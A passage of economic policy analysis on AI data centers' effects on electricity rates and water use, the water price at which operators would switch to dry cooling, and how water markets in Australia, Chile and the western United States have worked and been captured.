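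Utilities and technology companies reply, as the IEA does, that a large customer can lower other people's rates by helping to pay for existing plants and wires. Suppose a utility's plants and wires cost $1 billion a year and it sells 20 terawatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour carries 5 cents of fixed cost. If data centers buy another 5 terawatt-hours and serving them adds $100 million a year, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 4.4 cents for everyone. If serving them adds $400 million, it rises to 5.6 cents. At $250 million, it stays at 5 cents.

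The consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reviews existing analyses and finds no evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers in the past. Some of those analyses found that data centers paid more than it cost to serve them. Evergy, a utility in Kansas and Missouri, makes the same case for its own customers in Axios' *Data centers could cut your electric bill, Evergy says* (2025). A study for the utilities' trade association found that data centers had raised rates only in PJM, according to E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*.

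This evidence is better than Martin and Peskoe's on the overall effect, because theirs covers particular projects and contracts without adding up what data centers pay in total. Martin and Peskoe accept that a data center could overpay, but think a utility that overcharged would struggle to attract any. However, the absence of evidence for a subsidy is less reassuring where contracts are secret, and the calculations cover a period when many utilities had spare capacity. Gas plants are now much more expensive to build, so new supply is more likely to cost more than the old average. E3 itself considers it critical that utilities regularly update how they divide their costs, to prevent a shift onto other customers.

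Minimum payments make the reply more likely to hold in future, because they guarantee a utility years of revenue from each new site. But if household bills fall as data centers arrive, voters will have a reason to want more data centers, and a commission that raised the price enough to slow AI would take that benefit away.

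## What a higher water price would change in a data center

Chips need electricity to run, but they can be cooled without evaporating water. If water becomes too expensive, operators can switch to fans and refrigeration, which use more power. A high water price would therefore mostly change the cooling equipment, not the chips or the work they do.

### Where the water goes

Most data centers buy drinking water from the local utility, evaporate much of it to carry heat away, and send the rest to the sewer. In *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) collected figures for 65 large sites around the world. The typical site consumed 74 percent of the water it took in, meaning this share did not return to the local supply.

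Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) estimates that American data centers consumed 66 billion liters of water on site in 2023. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses operators' disclosures to estimate on-site consumption of about 79 billion liters in 2024 and 90 to 100 billion in 2025. Part of the rise from 2023 to 2024 comes from the different method, since the laboratory's average rate of water use would give only about 58 billion liters for 2024.

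Generating electricity for data centers uses much more water than the data centers use on site. The laboratory estimates that it consumed nearly 800 billion liters in 2023, or 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* objects that this includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. ITIF's own figure for plants that run on steam, such as coal and nuclear plants, is about 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, generating all the electricity that data centers used would have consumed about 310 billion liters, nearly five times the on-site total.

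Chip factories, the third user, rinse silicon wafers with ultrapure water (Kenny, *Water use in AI and Data Centres*). Han and colleagues cite a study that traced over 99 percent of one technology company's water footprint to its supply chain, though records of supply-chain water use are incomplete. A higher water price in the town that hosts a data center would not apply to the factories or to most of the power plants.

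### A small national total and a large local one

Irrigated crops in the United States consumed about 287 billion liters of water a day between 2010 and 2020, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Water use across the conterminous United States, water years 2010–20* (2025). At that rate, they consume in about eight hours as much as data centers consumed on site in all of 2025. Data centers account for less than 2 percent of the water that customers of public systems consume. Han and colleagues expect that share to reach 4 to 7 percent in 2030 if data centers become no more efficient.

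These comparisons are little comfort to a town with one treatment plant, because utilities rarely move water over long distances. The median site in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample took in about 460,000 liters a day, nearly seven times as much as a large office building, and the largest took in 15 million. Industry groups have claimed that most data centers use no more than a large office building, but 91 percent of the sample used more. (The office figures date from 2012, and the sample consists of sites run by big technology companies, so smaller data centers may fit the claim better.)

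The strain is worse because data centers need the most water on the hottest days, when lawns and households do too. A data center can use 3 to 30 times as much water on its peak day as on an average day. Han and colleagues describe plans for a Wisconsin site that would use about 87,000 liters on an average day but have the right to use 2.6 million. Evaporative cooling for 100 megawatts of servers typically requires 1.9 to 9.5 million liters a day of capacity. In the last national survey, from 2006, the average water system serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had 3.2 million liters a day of spare capacity.

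### Evaporating water or using more power

How much water an AI data center consumes depends on the equipment that releases its heat outdoors. Operators often describe their cooling as "closed-loop", which means that the loop reuses the same liquid but can give the impression that the cooling uses no water.

A dry cooler blows outside air over pipes, so it can't make the liquid inside them cooler than the air. An evaporative cooler can, because evaporating water absorbs heat. The drier the air, the further it can cool the liquid. Han and colleagues give about 29°C as a typical loop temperature for air-cooled servers and about 40°C for liquid-cooled ones. On a 35°C afternoon, a dry cooler can cool the liquid-cooled servers by itself. The air-cooled ones need either evaporation or a chiller, a large refrigeration machine that uses much more electricity than fans.

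Newer AI chips make dry cooling easier. ITIF reports that Nvidia's Rubin generation can be cooled with liquid at 45°C, which would bring water use close to zero even in warm climates. But in today's liquid-cooled racks, a fifth or more of the heat goes into the room's air. A one-gigawatt data center under construction in Indiana has a closed loop and will use no water for most of the year, yet its owner has secured 30 million liters a day for the hottest days.

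The clearest measurement of the extra power needed to avoid evaporative cooling comes from two Nevada sites with the same owner. The site that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6.4 to 10.2 percent more power for the same server load, averaged over a year. A comparison of whole companies suggests a smaller difference. Among the operators that Han and colleagues examined, one consumed 1.13 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of server power and another 0.14, and both used 8 or 9 percent more electricity than their servers did. This comparison is weaker because their sites are in different climates.

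Large companies have already made different choices about water use while adding compute. TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* gives Amazon's 2025 rate as 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour and Google's as 1.15. Amazon cools with air 90 percent of the time, and it used 2 percent less water in 2025 at the sites it owns, though its operations grew (Quartz, 2026). Google's water consumption rose 34 percent that year, nearly as fast as its electricity demand, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

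### The price at which operators give up water

Suppose the hypothetical 100-megawatt data center consumes 1 liter of water per kilowatt-hour and pays $2 per cubic meter (1,000 liters). It buys electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and would need 10 percent more with dry cooling. Each day it uses $4,800 worth of water (2,400 cubic meters) and $144,000 worth of electricity. If the site is full of H100s, the chip time is worth about $5.2 million a day.

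Dry cooling would eliminate the water bill and add $14,400 a day to the power bill. The operator would save money by switching once water cost more than $6 per cubic meter, triple its current price. The site would then use no water, and every chip would keep running. The extra power would cost about 0.3 percent of the value of the chip time, or 0.2 percent after subtracting the old water bill. If the operator could pass this cost on to customers, and the elasticity of demand for compute were -1, it would delay the growth of compute by about a day. Raising the price of water further, to $60 or $600, would cost the operator nothing more.

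The $2 price is still an assumption, but figures disclosed by operators can replace the other assumptions. Utilities generally bill for the water a customer takes in, which is more than the customer evaporates. The company with the Nevada sites took in about 1.45 liters per kilowatt-hour of server power. A colocation company, which rents space to other firms, probably took in about 2.1 liters per kilowatt-hour at its evaporative sites. Using the Nevada range for the extra power, the switching price is below $6 in both cases.

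| Case | Water taken in per day | Extra power for dry cooling | Price at which the operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 2,400 m³ | 10 percent | $6.00 per m³ |
| Company with the Nevada sites | 3,200 m³ | 6.4 to 10.2 percent | $2.90 to $4.60 per m³ |
| Colocation company | 4,550 m³ | 6.4 to 10.2 percent | $2.00 to $3.20 per m³ |
| Original assumptions, with no spare power | 2,400 m³ | 10 percent, taken from the chips | About $200 per m³ |

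These calculations leave out the cost of cooling equipment. It would take a higher water price to make an operator replace working evaporative coolers than to make one still designing its site choose a different system.

Dry cooling uses more electricity, so power plants would consume some of the water saved in town. At the laboratory's average of 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, generating the extra electricity consumes 0.45 liters for each liter the site saves. ITIF's regional figures imply about 0.8 liters in the Pacific Northwest, where hydropower dominates, and 0.05 in solar-heavy California. Extending the $6 price to all the water that power plants consume would add 2.7 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, or about 3 cents to the cost of running an H100 for an hour. At an elasticity of -1, that would cut compute by a little over 1 percent, or about a week of growth.

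A flat price per cubic meter also does little to reduce water use on peak days. The Wisconsin site would pay only about $190,000 a year at $6 per cubic meter, while the capacity it wants to reserve would cost $7 million to $28 million to build, at the unit costs that Han and colleagues use. A flat price could even encourage operators to install coolers that evaporate water only in hot weather, which reduces annual use but not peak use. The utility would do better to charge for reserved capacity, as AEP Ohio does for power lines, or to raise the price on days when water is short.

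### Hot days and full grid connections

On a very hot day the operator has more reason to keep using water. A technology company planning a campus in Louisiana says evaporative cooling reduces its electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent when the grid is at its summer peak. At 35 percent, dry cooling would need 54 percent more power, and the operator would keep using water that day at prices up to $32 per cubic meter.

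The company wanted a large water supply, so it had reason to emphasize the electricity savings from evaporative cooling. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American AI sites use only 14.5 percent more electricity than their servers do, averaged over a year, which suggests that savings of 35 percent are rare. Even on the company's figures, the extra power for dry cooling would cost $78,000 a day, or 1.5 percent of the value of the chip time. Dry cooling can also work in hot climates, as a 54-megawatt data center in Phoenix was using it in 2019. Some Arizona sites have evaporated more than 9 liters per kilowatt-hour in their worst month. At that rate, a water price of $3.60 would be enough to make the operator switch to dry cooling, even if it used 54 percent more power.

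The operator's problem is much harder if it can't get more power. If the grid connection were limited to 100 megawatts, dry cooling would have to take its power from the chips, and the site would lose about 9 percent of its computing, worth $476,000 a day. The operator would keep evaporating water until it cost about $200 per cubic meter, a hundred times the assumed price. Only then would a water price reduce compute, and the loss would stay at 9 percent however much higher the price went.

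An electricity price of $2,000 per megawatt-hour, from the earlier hot-summer example, has the same effect. The extra tenth of a kilowatt-hour that dry cooling uses to save a liter of water would cost 20 cents, so that liter would be worth 20 cents to the operator. Scarcity pricing for electricity alone would push data centers to use more water on the days when the town has the least to spare. If both resources had scarcity prices, operators would save whichever was scarcer, which is close to the joint planning of water and power that Han and colleagues recommend.

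Han and colleagues also compare the cost of building water capacity with the cost of building generators. Enough water capacity to cool 100 megawatts of servers would cost $12.5 million to $62.5 million. Generators to supply the power that water cooling saves would cost about $37 million in the South and $71 million in the Northeast. The authors assume that the site needs twice as much generating capacity as it uses. Without that assumption, the generators would cost half as much, and water would not be clearly cheaper.

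### When a utility refuses

Some utilities have refused requests for water instead of raising the price. When a company wanted about 23 million liters a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water." West Des Moines Water Works, in Iowa, said in 2022 that it would consider new data centers only if they could greatly reduce their peak use.

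An operator with spare power responds to a refusal of water as it would to any price above $6, by installing dry cooling and building anyway. The data centers that Loudoun Water serves in Northern Virginia have about 4,000 megawatts of servers and took in 41 million liters of water on their peak day in 2024. Han and colleagues estimate that full evaporative cooling would have required 76 to 190 million liters, probably more than the utility could have supplied. Most of the sites used dry cooling, partly because of that limit, and companies still built there. PPC Land reports that in June 2026 Google broke ground on a data center designed for air cooling in Horndal, Sweden, where residents had worried about a nearby lake.

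A refusal has more effect where power is also short, because the operator can't pay $200 per cubic meter to get around it and has to give up the 9 percent of its computing. Late delivery can matter too. Han and colleagues warn that the Indiana data center may not run at full capacity until 2031, when the utility finishes the works that will supply its 30 million liters a day. The owner could presumably run more chips sooner by installing chillers, if it could find the power for them.

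## How water markets work and what they have achieved

A data center company that a water utility turns away may still be able to buy water from someone who already has a right to it. In dry regions, the seller is usually a farmer. Where the law allows the sale, the data center gets its water and some farmland goes unirrigated.

### The parts of a water market

A water market starts with a limit on the total that users may take from a river or aquifer. Without one, a newcomer can put in a pump without paying anyone. The government divides that total into rights. In Australia's Murray-Darling Basin, a right entitles its owner to a share of whatever water is available that year. *Droughts, deluges, and (river) diversions* (Rafey, 2020) describes how official formulas turn reservoir levels, snowmelt and expected river flows into a yearly percentage for each region. From 2007 to 2015, owners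 received on average about 65 percent of the volume written on their rights, and in the worst drought year some regions received almost nothing. In a drought, most western American states instead fill the oldest rights in full before newer ones get anything.

Officials need meters to check that nobody takes more than their share. Australian rules count a meter as accurate if it is within 5 percent, according to the Inspector-General of Water Compliance's *Metering Report Card* (2025). Officials also need a register of who owns each right and how much water is left in each account, or a farmer could sell the same water twice.

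The owner can then sell one season's water and keep the right, or sell the right permanently. A rice farmer might sell a season's water during a drought and plant again the next year, while a growing town would rather buy the right.

Suppose a rice grower and an orchard each hold a right to 500 megaliters of water a year (a megaliter is 1,000 cubic meters), and a drought cuts the year's allocation to 60 percent, or 300 megaliters each. After other costs, the rice grower earns $150 per megaliter and the orchard earns $700. The orchard needs 500 megaliters to water all its trees. Without trade, the rice grower earns $45,000 and the orchard $210,000.

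If the rice grower sells 200 megaliters to the orchard at $400 each, it earns $80,000 from the sale and another $15,000 from rice grown with the remaining 100 megaliters, for a total of $95,000. The orchard can now water every tree and earns $350,000, or $270,000 after paying for the water. Together they are $110,000 better off. Any price between $150 and $700 per megaliter would benefit both, and the price determines only how they divide the gain. They use 600 megaliters in total whether they trade or not.

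### The Murray-Darling Basin

The Murray-Darling Basin, in southeastern Australia, has the largest water market in the world. Governments have capped withdrawals from its rivers since the mid-1990s, and farmers began trading seasonal water locally at about the same time. Permanent sales outside local irrigation districts were rare until a 2007 federal law overrode local bans on them. The current limits took effect in 2019 and cover towns and industry as well as farms. Users took 11,064 gigaliters from the rivers in 2023–24 and another 1,232 from underground, according to the Inspector-General of Water Compliance's *Sustainable Diversion Limit Compliance Statement for 2023-2024* (2025). (A gigaliter is 1,000 megaliters.)

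*Water Markets Report* (2025), by the consultancy Ricardo, counts A$235 million of seasonal trade in 2024–25, at an average of A$153 per megaliter. Buyers also spent A$771 million on permanent rights to 198 gigaliters, or about A$3,900 per megaliter. All permanent rights, including those not sold that year, were worth A$31.9 billion.

Seasonal prices vary with the weather. The average was A$624 per megaliter in 2008, at the height of a long drought, and A$23 in 2012, after heavy rain. On July 9, 2026, with the basin's reservoirs 54 percent full, water on one stretch of the Murray River cost A$426, according to ABARES's *Weekly Australian Climate, Water and Agricultural Update* (2026), a government bulletin. By August 27 the price had fallen to A$325.

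Prices differ across the basin because the water has to flow from seller to buyer. At a narrow stretch called the Barmah Choke, the Murray can carry only 7,000 to 10,000 megaliters a day before it spills into the surrounding forest. Officials close a trade route when too much water has been traded in one direction. ABARES listed three routes as closed on August 27. When the route from the Goulburn valley to the Murray reopened in July 2025, it had room for 99,775 megaliters, but buyers and sellers applied to move 195,207. The Victorian Water Register's *Post trade summary and report for July 2025 trade openings now available* (2025) shows that officials processed the 436 applications in random order and approved 232.

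Enforcement is less complete than the market's reputation suggests. The irrigation company Murrumbidgee Irrigation tells its customers in *Water Management 101* that users fully comply with the limits. The Inspector-General found that all 78 areas it could assess had complied, but it couldn't assess another 31, and the assessment doesn't yet cover most of the water taken in the basin. Some farmers also capture floodwater before it reaches a river. Officials use a computer model to estimate both how much of this water farmers may take and how much they actually take, so the two amounts always match.

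### Northern Colorado

The much smaller Colorado-Big Thompson Project carries water through the Rocky Mountains to 33 cities and towns and 120 irrigation companies north of Denver. Owners hold units, and each year the board of Northern Water, the public agency that distributes the water, decides how much a unit will yield. For 2026 it chose 80 percent, so 100 units yield 80 acre-feet (Northern Water, 2026). An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic meters. Because the project supplements local rivers, the board usually sets a higher percentage in dry years, the reverse of what happens in the Murray-Darling.

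Colorado-Big Thompson units trade easily because buyers don't need a water court's approval, as they would for most water rights in Colorado. Northern Water's *Colorado-Big Thompson Project Units Market Price Historical Data* lists a unit's price as $1.50 in 1960, $1,500 in 1990, $67,000 in 2023 and $57,487 in 2025. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports higher figures from the consulting firm WestWater Research, $85,000 per acre-foot in 2025, down from $101,000 in 2022, probably because a unit usually yields less than an acre-foot. WestWater attributes the fall to builders starting fewer homes. In Arizona, where water is scarcer, prices rose 75 percent.

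Northern Water charges farmers $36.07 a year per unit and cities and factories $56.17, according to its *Assessments and Water Rate Study*. These charges barely reflect what the water is worth. A farmer who could sell a unit for $57,487 and earn 7 percent on the money gives up about $4,000 a year by keeping it. Most buyers are not farmers. KUNC's *Price of Key Northern Colorado Water Supply Reaches New Peak* (2018) describes developers buying units because they have to supply water for what they build.

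### How much trade is worth

The best estimate of the gains from trade is for the Murray-Darling. Rafey (2023), the published version of the 2020 paper, used a government survey of irrigated farms from 2007 to 2015 to estimate how much each farm's output depended on its water. Better farmers probably use more water, so a simple comparison would mistake the effect of their skill for the effect of water. Rafey avoided this by using the yearly allocation percentages, which change a farm's water supply for reasons unrelated to the farmer's skill. Rafey then compared what the farms produced after trading with what they would have produced using only the water they started with.

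Trade raised farm output by 4 to 6 percent, as much as avoiding an 8 to 12 percent cut in everyone's water would have. The gains were largest in drought. In the 2020 version, seasonal trade was worth 14.9 percent of output for the quarter of farms with the least rain and 1.7 percent for the quarter with the most. In wet years, Rafey could not distinguish the gain from zero. The estimate covers only farm output, so it leaves out any losses to towns or rivers.

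Rafey compared trade with no trade under the same limit. Ayres, Meng and Plantinga (2019), in *Do Environmental Markets Improve on Open Access?*, measured the combined effect of the limit and trade. They studied an aquifer in southern California's Mojave Desert where a groundwater market covered only part of the area. Landowners inside the market had tradable rights under a yearly cap on pumping, while those outside could still pump freely. The study compared land values on either side of the boundary and found a substantial net benefit from the market. The researchers consider this a minimum. One reason it may be too low is that neighbors outside also benefit from a fuller aquifer when landowners inside pump less. The study did not look at who received the gains, as UC Santa Barbara's *A System for Success* acknowledges.

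California's market for river water works less smoothly than the Murray-Darling's, where an online platform can complete a sale within a day. *Transaction Costs and the Gains from Trade in Water Markets* (Hagerty, 2025) notes that businesses in San Diego paid $2,855 per acre-foot in 2023, while farmers in the Imperial Valley, less than two hours' drive away, paid $20. Hagerty used past sales to estimate the cost of completing a deal, including the search for a partner, legal work, official reviews and the risk of delay. The median was 54 percent of the price. Because California has no standard system for metering what users take, a seller who leaves a field unplanted has to document 5 to 20 years of its crops to prove that the water would otherwise have been used.

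Yet Hagerty estimates that removing all these costs would bring gains worth only 1 to 3 percent of what Californians spend on water. New trades would be worth $211 million to $559 million a year, and savings on existing trades would add $5 million to $85 million. Water is heavy and expensive to pump, so much of the price gap between San Diego and the Imperial Valley would remain.

The gains are also small because demand doesn't respond strongly to price. Hagerty estimated the response from the yearly deliveries of state and federal water projects, which change with the weather and allocation rules. For water districts that trade, the price elasticity is -0.69, so a 10 percent higher price goes with about 7 percent less use. These districts supply both cities and farms, so the estimate is only a rough guide to city households.

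### The limit does the saving

When seasonal water reached A$624 per megaliter in 2008, officials had already set the total farmers could use through that year's allocations, and the price determined which farmers got it. The high price therefore did not reduce farmers' total use. The economist John Dales made this point in 1968, when water markets were still mostly an idea. In a passage that Rafey quotes, he called the price signals from such a market "largely echoes" of the government's decision about how many rights to issue.

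Water trading can increase total use if there is no firm limit on withdrawals. Before trading, many Australian farmers left part of their allocation in the river because they had no use for it. Once they could sell that water, buyers would use it, leaving less in the river. Caps on total withdrawals stopped this.

Governments have since moved more than 2,000 gigaliters from farms and other users to the environment, partly by buying rights from willing sellers and leaving the water in the rivers, according to the Murray–Darling Basin Authority. The market made the cut easier to accept because sellers were paid, but the saving came from the government's decision to take the water out of use. The government is still buying. *Cotton Australia sounds alarm over 45 GL water buyback* (Kelly, 2026) reports that officials expected to have more than 400 gigaliters of a 450-gigaliter target by the end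 of 2026.

A water market is therefore a kind of cap-and-trade, a system of tradable permits with a fixed total, which some authors have proposed for compute. A utility that raises its price without fixing a total relies instead on the price to reduce use. If its customers responded as Hagerty's water districts do, it could cut use by 20 percent by raising the price about 38 percent.

A water market could slow AI only through its limit on water use, which would not stop an operator with enough power for dry cooling.

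### What a data center could pay a farmer

The hypothetical 100-megawatt data center would switch to dry cooling once water cost more than $6 per cubic meter, or $6,000 per megaliter. If treating and delivering the water cost $2 per cubic meter, the operator could pay a farmer up to $4,000 per megaliter. That is more than nine times the drought price of A$624 per megaliter, which was about US$420 at the exchange rate in Rafey's paper.

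Few farms could outbid the data center for water. Kelly cites an industry estimate that a megaliter grows about A$1,000 worth of cotton, before the farmer's other costs. Orchards and vineyards bring in about A$2,200 per megaliter, on Rafey's averages. The data center's 876 megaliters a year would irrigate about 155 hectares of annual crops such as rice, roughly half the irrigated land of an average farm in the survey. The operator could pay that farmer several times the value of the harvest.

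Northern Colorado is an exception because cities have already bid up the price. At $85,000 per acre-foot, a permanent right to 876 megaliters a year would cost about $60 million. The company could easily afford this, since it is less than 12 days of chip rental for a site full of H100s, but it might have better uses for the money. At 7 percent interest, the right would cost about $4.80 per cubic meter. Treatment and delivery add $2, for a total of $6.80, which is slightly more than the cost of avoiding water use. An operator with spare power would therefore choose dry cooling, while one whose grid connection was full would buy the water.

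### The case for letting data centers buy

Shawn Regan's March 2026 article in Reason presents this ability to outbid farmers as a virtue. Regan notes that Arizona's data centers used 905 million gallons of water in 2025, while golf courses around Phoenix use about 29 billion a year. But Regan thinks the important question is whether a new user has to persuade an existing one to give up water at a price they both accept, rather than how much each uses. Farms account for roughly 85 percent of water use in the American West. Regan cites an estimate that cutting that share by nine percentage points would free as much water as all homes, shops and factories there use.

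Regan adds that city water rates leave out scarcity, so data centers have little reason to conserve, and existing users get no compensation for the extra demand. Regan wants corrected rates, faster approval of sales, clearer rights and more water banks, which make trading easier. Eastern states, where rights are harder to define and transfer, would have to develop them first.

Regan's argument is strong for the seller but weaker for everyone else who depends on the water. According to the article, secure and transferable rights allow new demand to be met without harming existing users, but the example of the two farms shows how that can fail. Suppose a 35-megawatt data center arrives in the dry year and wants 300 megaliters. It can outbid the orchard, so the price rises to $700 a megaliter, the most the orchard would pay. The rice grower sells all 300 megaliters for $210,000, which is $115,000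 more than before. The orchard still has its right but can no longer gain by buying extra water, so it earns $210,000 instead of $270,000 and some of its trees go dry.

The rice grower gained more than the orchard lost, but the orchard's owner and the people who work for the rice grower still lose. Farm workers, seed merchants and truck drivers hold no water rights, so nobody has to pay them when the water leaves. Kelly quotes Matt Linnegar, head of the growers' group Cotton Australia, making this complaint about the government's water purchases, and it would apply equally to a data center's. Some deals do compensate the town. The Imperial Valley's contract to send water to San Diego, for example, included a $20 million fund for local harm. Hagerty notes that districts controlled by landowners tend to be more willing to sell than those whose boards answer to all voters.

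Some of the slow approvals that Regan wants to speed up are meant to protect downstream water users. Part of the water applied to a field drains back to the river, and someone downstream uses it. If the farmer sells the whole amount to a data center that evaporates most of it, the downstream user loses water without having agreed to the sale. Reviews try to limit each sale to what the crop would have consumed. Hagerty considers some of this scrutiny worthwhile, though the reviews aim to prevent all harm instead of weighing it against the benefits.

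Western water law gave the best rights to whoever claimed the water first. In *Amoral Water Markets?*, the legal scholars Börk and Ziaja object that adding a market would make this allocation harder to undo. A data center would pay the holders of those rights, however they came by them. Changing who holds the rights would answer this objection, but it would also threaten the security that Regan thinks a market needs.

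A town with one treatment plant may mainly be short of pipes and pumps, a shortage that buying water from farmers would not fix. Regan would have large projects pay for such equipment themselves, which would protect other customers' bills and give the town one less reason to refuse a data center.

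## How water markets failed and who captured them

Regan's case for letting data centers buy water depends on a government setting a sensible limit, measuring what people take and distributing the rights fairly. Governments in Chile, Australia and the western United States each got some of this wrong, and the gains usually went to people who already had water or the money to buy it.

### Chile's permanent rights

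Galaz (2004) describes Chile as the leading example of free-market water policy. The military government's 1981 Water Code separated water from land, so an owner could sell one and keep the other. The state granted rights to unclaimed water for free and in perpetuity. Chile Sustentable, a campaign group, complains in *Conflicts over Water in Chile* (2015) that the state then had no power to intervene, so water could move to a new user only through a sale.

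Applicants did not have to justify the amount of water they asked for, and they paid no fee if they never used it. The code also created a special right for hydroelectric plants, which run water through turbines and return it to the river. Endesa, the state power company, collected many of these rights and kept them when it was privatized in the late 1980s.

An owner who leaves a water right unused normally loses money by not selling it. But a power company has a reason to keep an unused right, because a rival can't build a dam without a right to the flow. Suppose a rival offers $10 million for the right, but its new plant would lower electricity prices enough to cost the owner $3 million a year. At 7 percent interest, the $10 million would earn $700,000 a year, so the owner does better by refusing.

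Hydroelectric rights could also hurt farmers without using up water, since a dam can hold water back in the growing season and release it months later. In *Represas y mercados*, Bauer (2011) concludes that hydropower held a privileged position in a weakly regulated system, and that government agencies acted accordingly.

Galaz uses game theory to explain why stronger users violated the rights of poorer ones. If a neighbor's illegal pumping costs a small farmer $2,000 in crops and a lawsuit would cost $5,000, the neighbor knows the farmer won't sue.

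In 2005 Chile introduced a yearly fee on unused water rights, which doubles after five years and again after ten. The fee gave power companies a reason to give up rights, but they could also avoid it by building dams to use the water. Bauer calls the reform minor and thinks it favored hydropower, as the original code had. A larger reform in 2022 gave priority to drinking water and sanitation, limited new rights to renewable terms of 30 years, and allowed the state to cancel rights left unused for long periods. But owners already held rights to most of the dependable water in the dry north and center, and they keep those rights indefinitely as long as they use them.

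### How politics set the Murray-Darling limit

Australia's 2007 Water Act required the Murray–Darling Basin Authority to limit water use to a level the environment could sustain. In 2010 the Authority published a guide estimating that users would have to give up between 3,000 and 7,600 gigaliters a year. Farming towns protested, and the final plan in 2012 set the reduction at 2,750 gigaliters a year.

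A South Australian royal commission concluded in 2019 that politics had driven this figure, which "had to start with a '2'". According to Monaghan's *What were the key findings of the SA Murray-Darling Basin Royal Commission?*, the commission also criticized the Authority for weighing farm incomes and jobs against the environment when setting the limit, although the Act required it to put the environment first. The commission called it negligent to ignore the national science agency's advice to take climate change into account.

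The Authority says it acted lawfully and used the best available science, according to SBS's *Murray-Darling authority acted unlawfully*. The commission heard an incomplete case because the federal government stopped its officials from giving evidence. South Australia also lies at the downstream end of the river and benefits whenever other states take less water. Still, the lowest figure in the Authority's own 2010 range was higher than the one it finally chose, which fits the commission's account.

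Governments were also slow to carry out the plan. They had promised to recover 450 gigaliters on top of the 2,750, but the South Australian Government's *Response to the Murray-Darling Basin Royal Commission Report* (2023) reports that only about 12 were recovered in 11 years. Governments also cut 605 gigaliters from the 2,750 target in exchange for engineering projects that were supposed to help the environment with less water.

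Irrigators gained from the delay and from how governments chose to recover water. For years, officials preferred subsidizing more efficient irrigation equipment to buying water rights. The commission found that buying rights would have cost taxpayers much less per megaliter. Recovery sped up after the federal parliament removed a legal ceiling on purchases in 2023.

### Missing meters

In July 2017, the television program Four Corners alleged that irrigators on the Barwon-Darling, a river system in northern New South Wales, had pumped during bans, taken far more than their share and tampered with meters. They had allegedly taken some water that taxpayers had bought for the environment. The program also broadcast a recording in which a senior official appeared to offer irrigation lobbyists restricted government information.

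The state asked a retired senior civil servant to investigate. Matthews (2017), in *Independent investigation into NSW water management and compliance*, left the individual theft allegations to other inquiries but called enforcement "ineffectual" and found that some cases had gone unresolved for far too long. The state's anti-corruption commission later found no corrupt conduct, though it criticized the water department for favoring irrigators.

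Matthews recommended an independent regulator, public access to each user's meter readings and trades, and a rule of "no metering, no pumping". Utility Magazine's *Report into Murray-Darling Basin allegations revealed* (2017) reports that Matthews feared officials would delay or dilute the changes.

The NSW water regulator opened in 2018 and had won 130 convictions by March 2026, according to the Audit Office of NSW's *Water management and regulation in NSW* (2026). Metering has progressed more slowly. In early 2026, only 37 percent of licensed water in the state had metering equipment that met the rules, or 70 percent excluding pumps and other works that officials assumed were inactive. The target was 95 percent by December 1, 2026 (NSW Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water, *Non-urban metering review implementation quarterly report*, 2026).

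The Audit Office also found that the water department had never assessed the reforms' overall results, and that poor data prevented the regulator from showing that it was effective. So nobody knows how much illegal pumping has stopped in the nine years since the scandal.

### Brokers and inside information

Farmers also distrusted the people who traded water. *Murray–Darling Basin water markets inquiry* (2021), by Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, examined trading records from 2012 onward. It found that the market was worth an average of A$1.8 billion a year, that very few rules governed the conduct of brokers and traders, and that no agency oversaw them.

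One gap was insider trading. Suppose officials are about to announce that a wet month has raised the year's allocation, which will lower the price from A$400 to A$300 per megaliter. A trader who hears a day early can sell 1,000 megaliters and buy them back after the announcement, making A$100,000 at the expense of the farmers on the other side of the trade.

The ACCC found no evidence that investors had used market power or manipulation to raise prices in the connected rivers of the southern basin, though many irrigators suspected it. It did find that professional traders and large agribusinesses were best placed to understand such a complicated market. It also found that the trading rules did not adequately reflect the rivers' limited capacity, so trade had caused congestion and environmental damage. When an orchard far downstream buys water, neither buyer nor seller pays for the damage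 the extra flow causes along the way.

The ACCC recommended repairing the market and creating a new agency to oversee it. The government instead gave the ACCC the job of enforcing the bans on manipulation and insider trading, which took effect on July 1, 2026, more than five years after the inquiry. The Australian Government (2025) also introduced a mandatory code of conduct for brokers and other intermediaries.

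### The Kern Water Bank

The Kern Water Bank covers about 20,000 acres of California's Central Valley. Its managers let water sink into the ground in wet years and pump it out in dry ones. California bought the land as a public reserve against drought and spent $74 million on the purchase, planning and early construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Massive Farm Owned by L.A. Man Uses Water Bank*.

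In December 1994, after closed meetings, California officials and the large agencies that buy water from the state agreed to transfer the Kern Water Bank's land to a local agency in Kern County. That agency then transferred it to the Kern Water Bank Authority, a joint body of local water districts and private interests. Krieger (2025), who runs a campaign group that opposes the deal, writes that Paramount Farms, a nut grower owned by the billionaire Stewart Resnick, controls 58 percent of the bank and has sold water to cities at a premium during droughts.

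In exchange for the site, the local agencies gave up claims to 45,000 acre-feet of state water a year, though critics dismiss this as "paper water" because the state had never been able to deliver everything it had promised. The Kern Water Bank Authority says its members raised $46 million for major construction through assessments, bonds and commercial loans, while state grants supplied $7.4 million. The members paid for much of what they use, but the state never tested whether anyone else would have paid more for the site.

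Opponents have fought the deal in court for decades. In 2000 an appeal court ordered a new environmental report but did not undo the transfer. It did so partly because the first report had not properly considered keeping a contract clause that would have reduced everyone's entitlements in a permanent shortage (Perkins Coie). Water agencies and others sued again in 2010, calling the transfer an unlawful gift of a state asset (Adelman 2010, *Lawsuit challenges California water bank deal*). Another judge required more environmental review but refused to reopen the transfer, according to the planning newsletter CP&DR.

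### Queen Creek buys a farm's water

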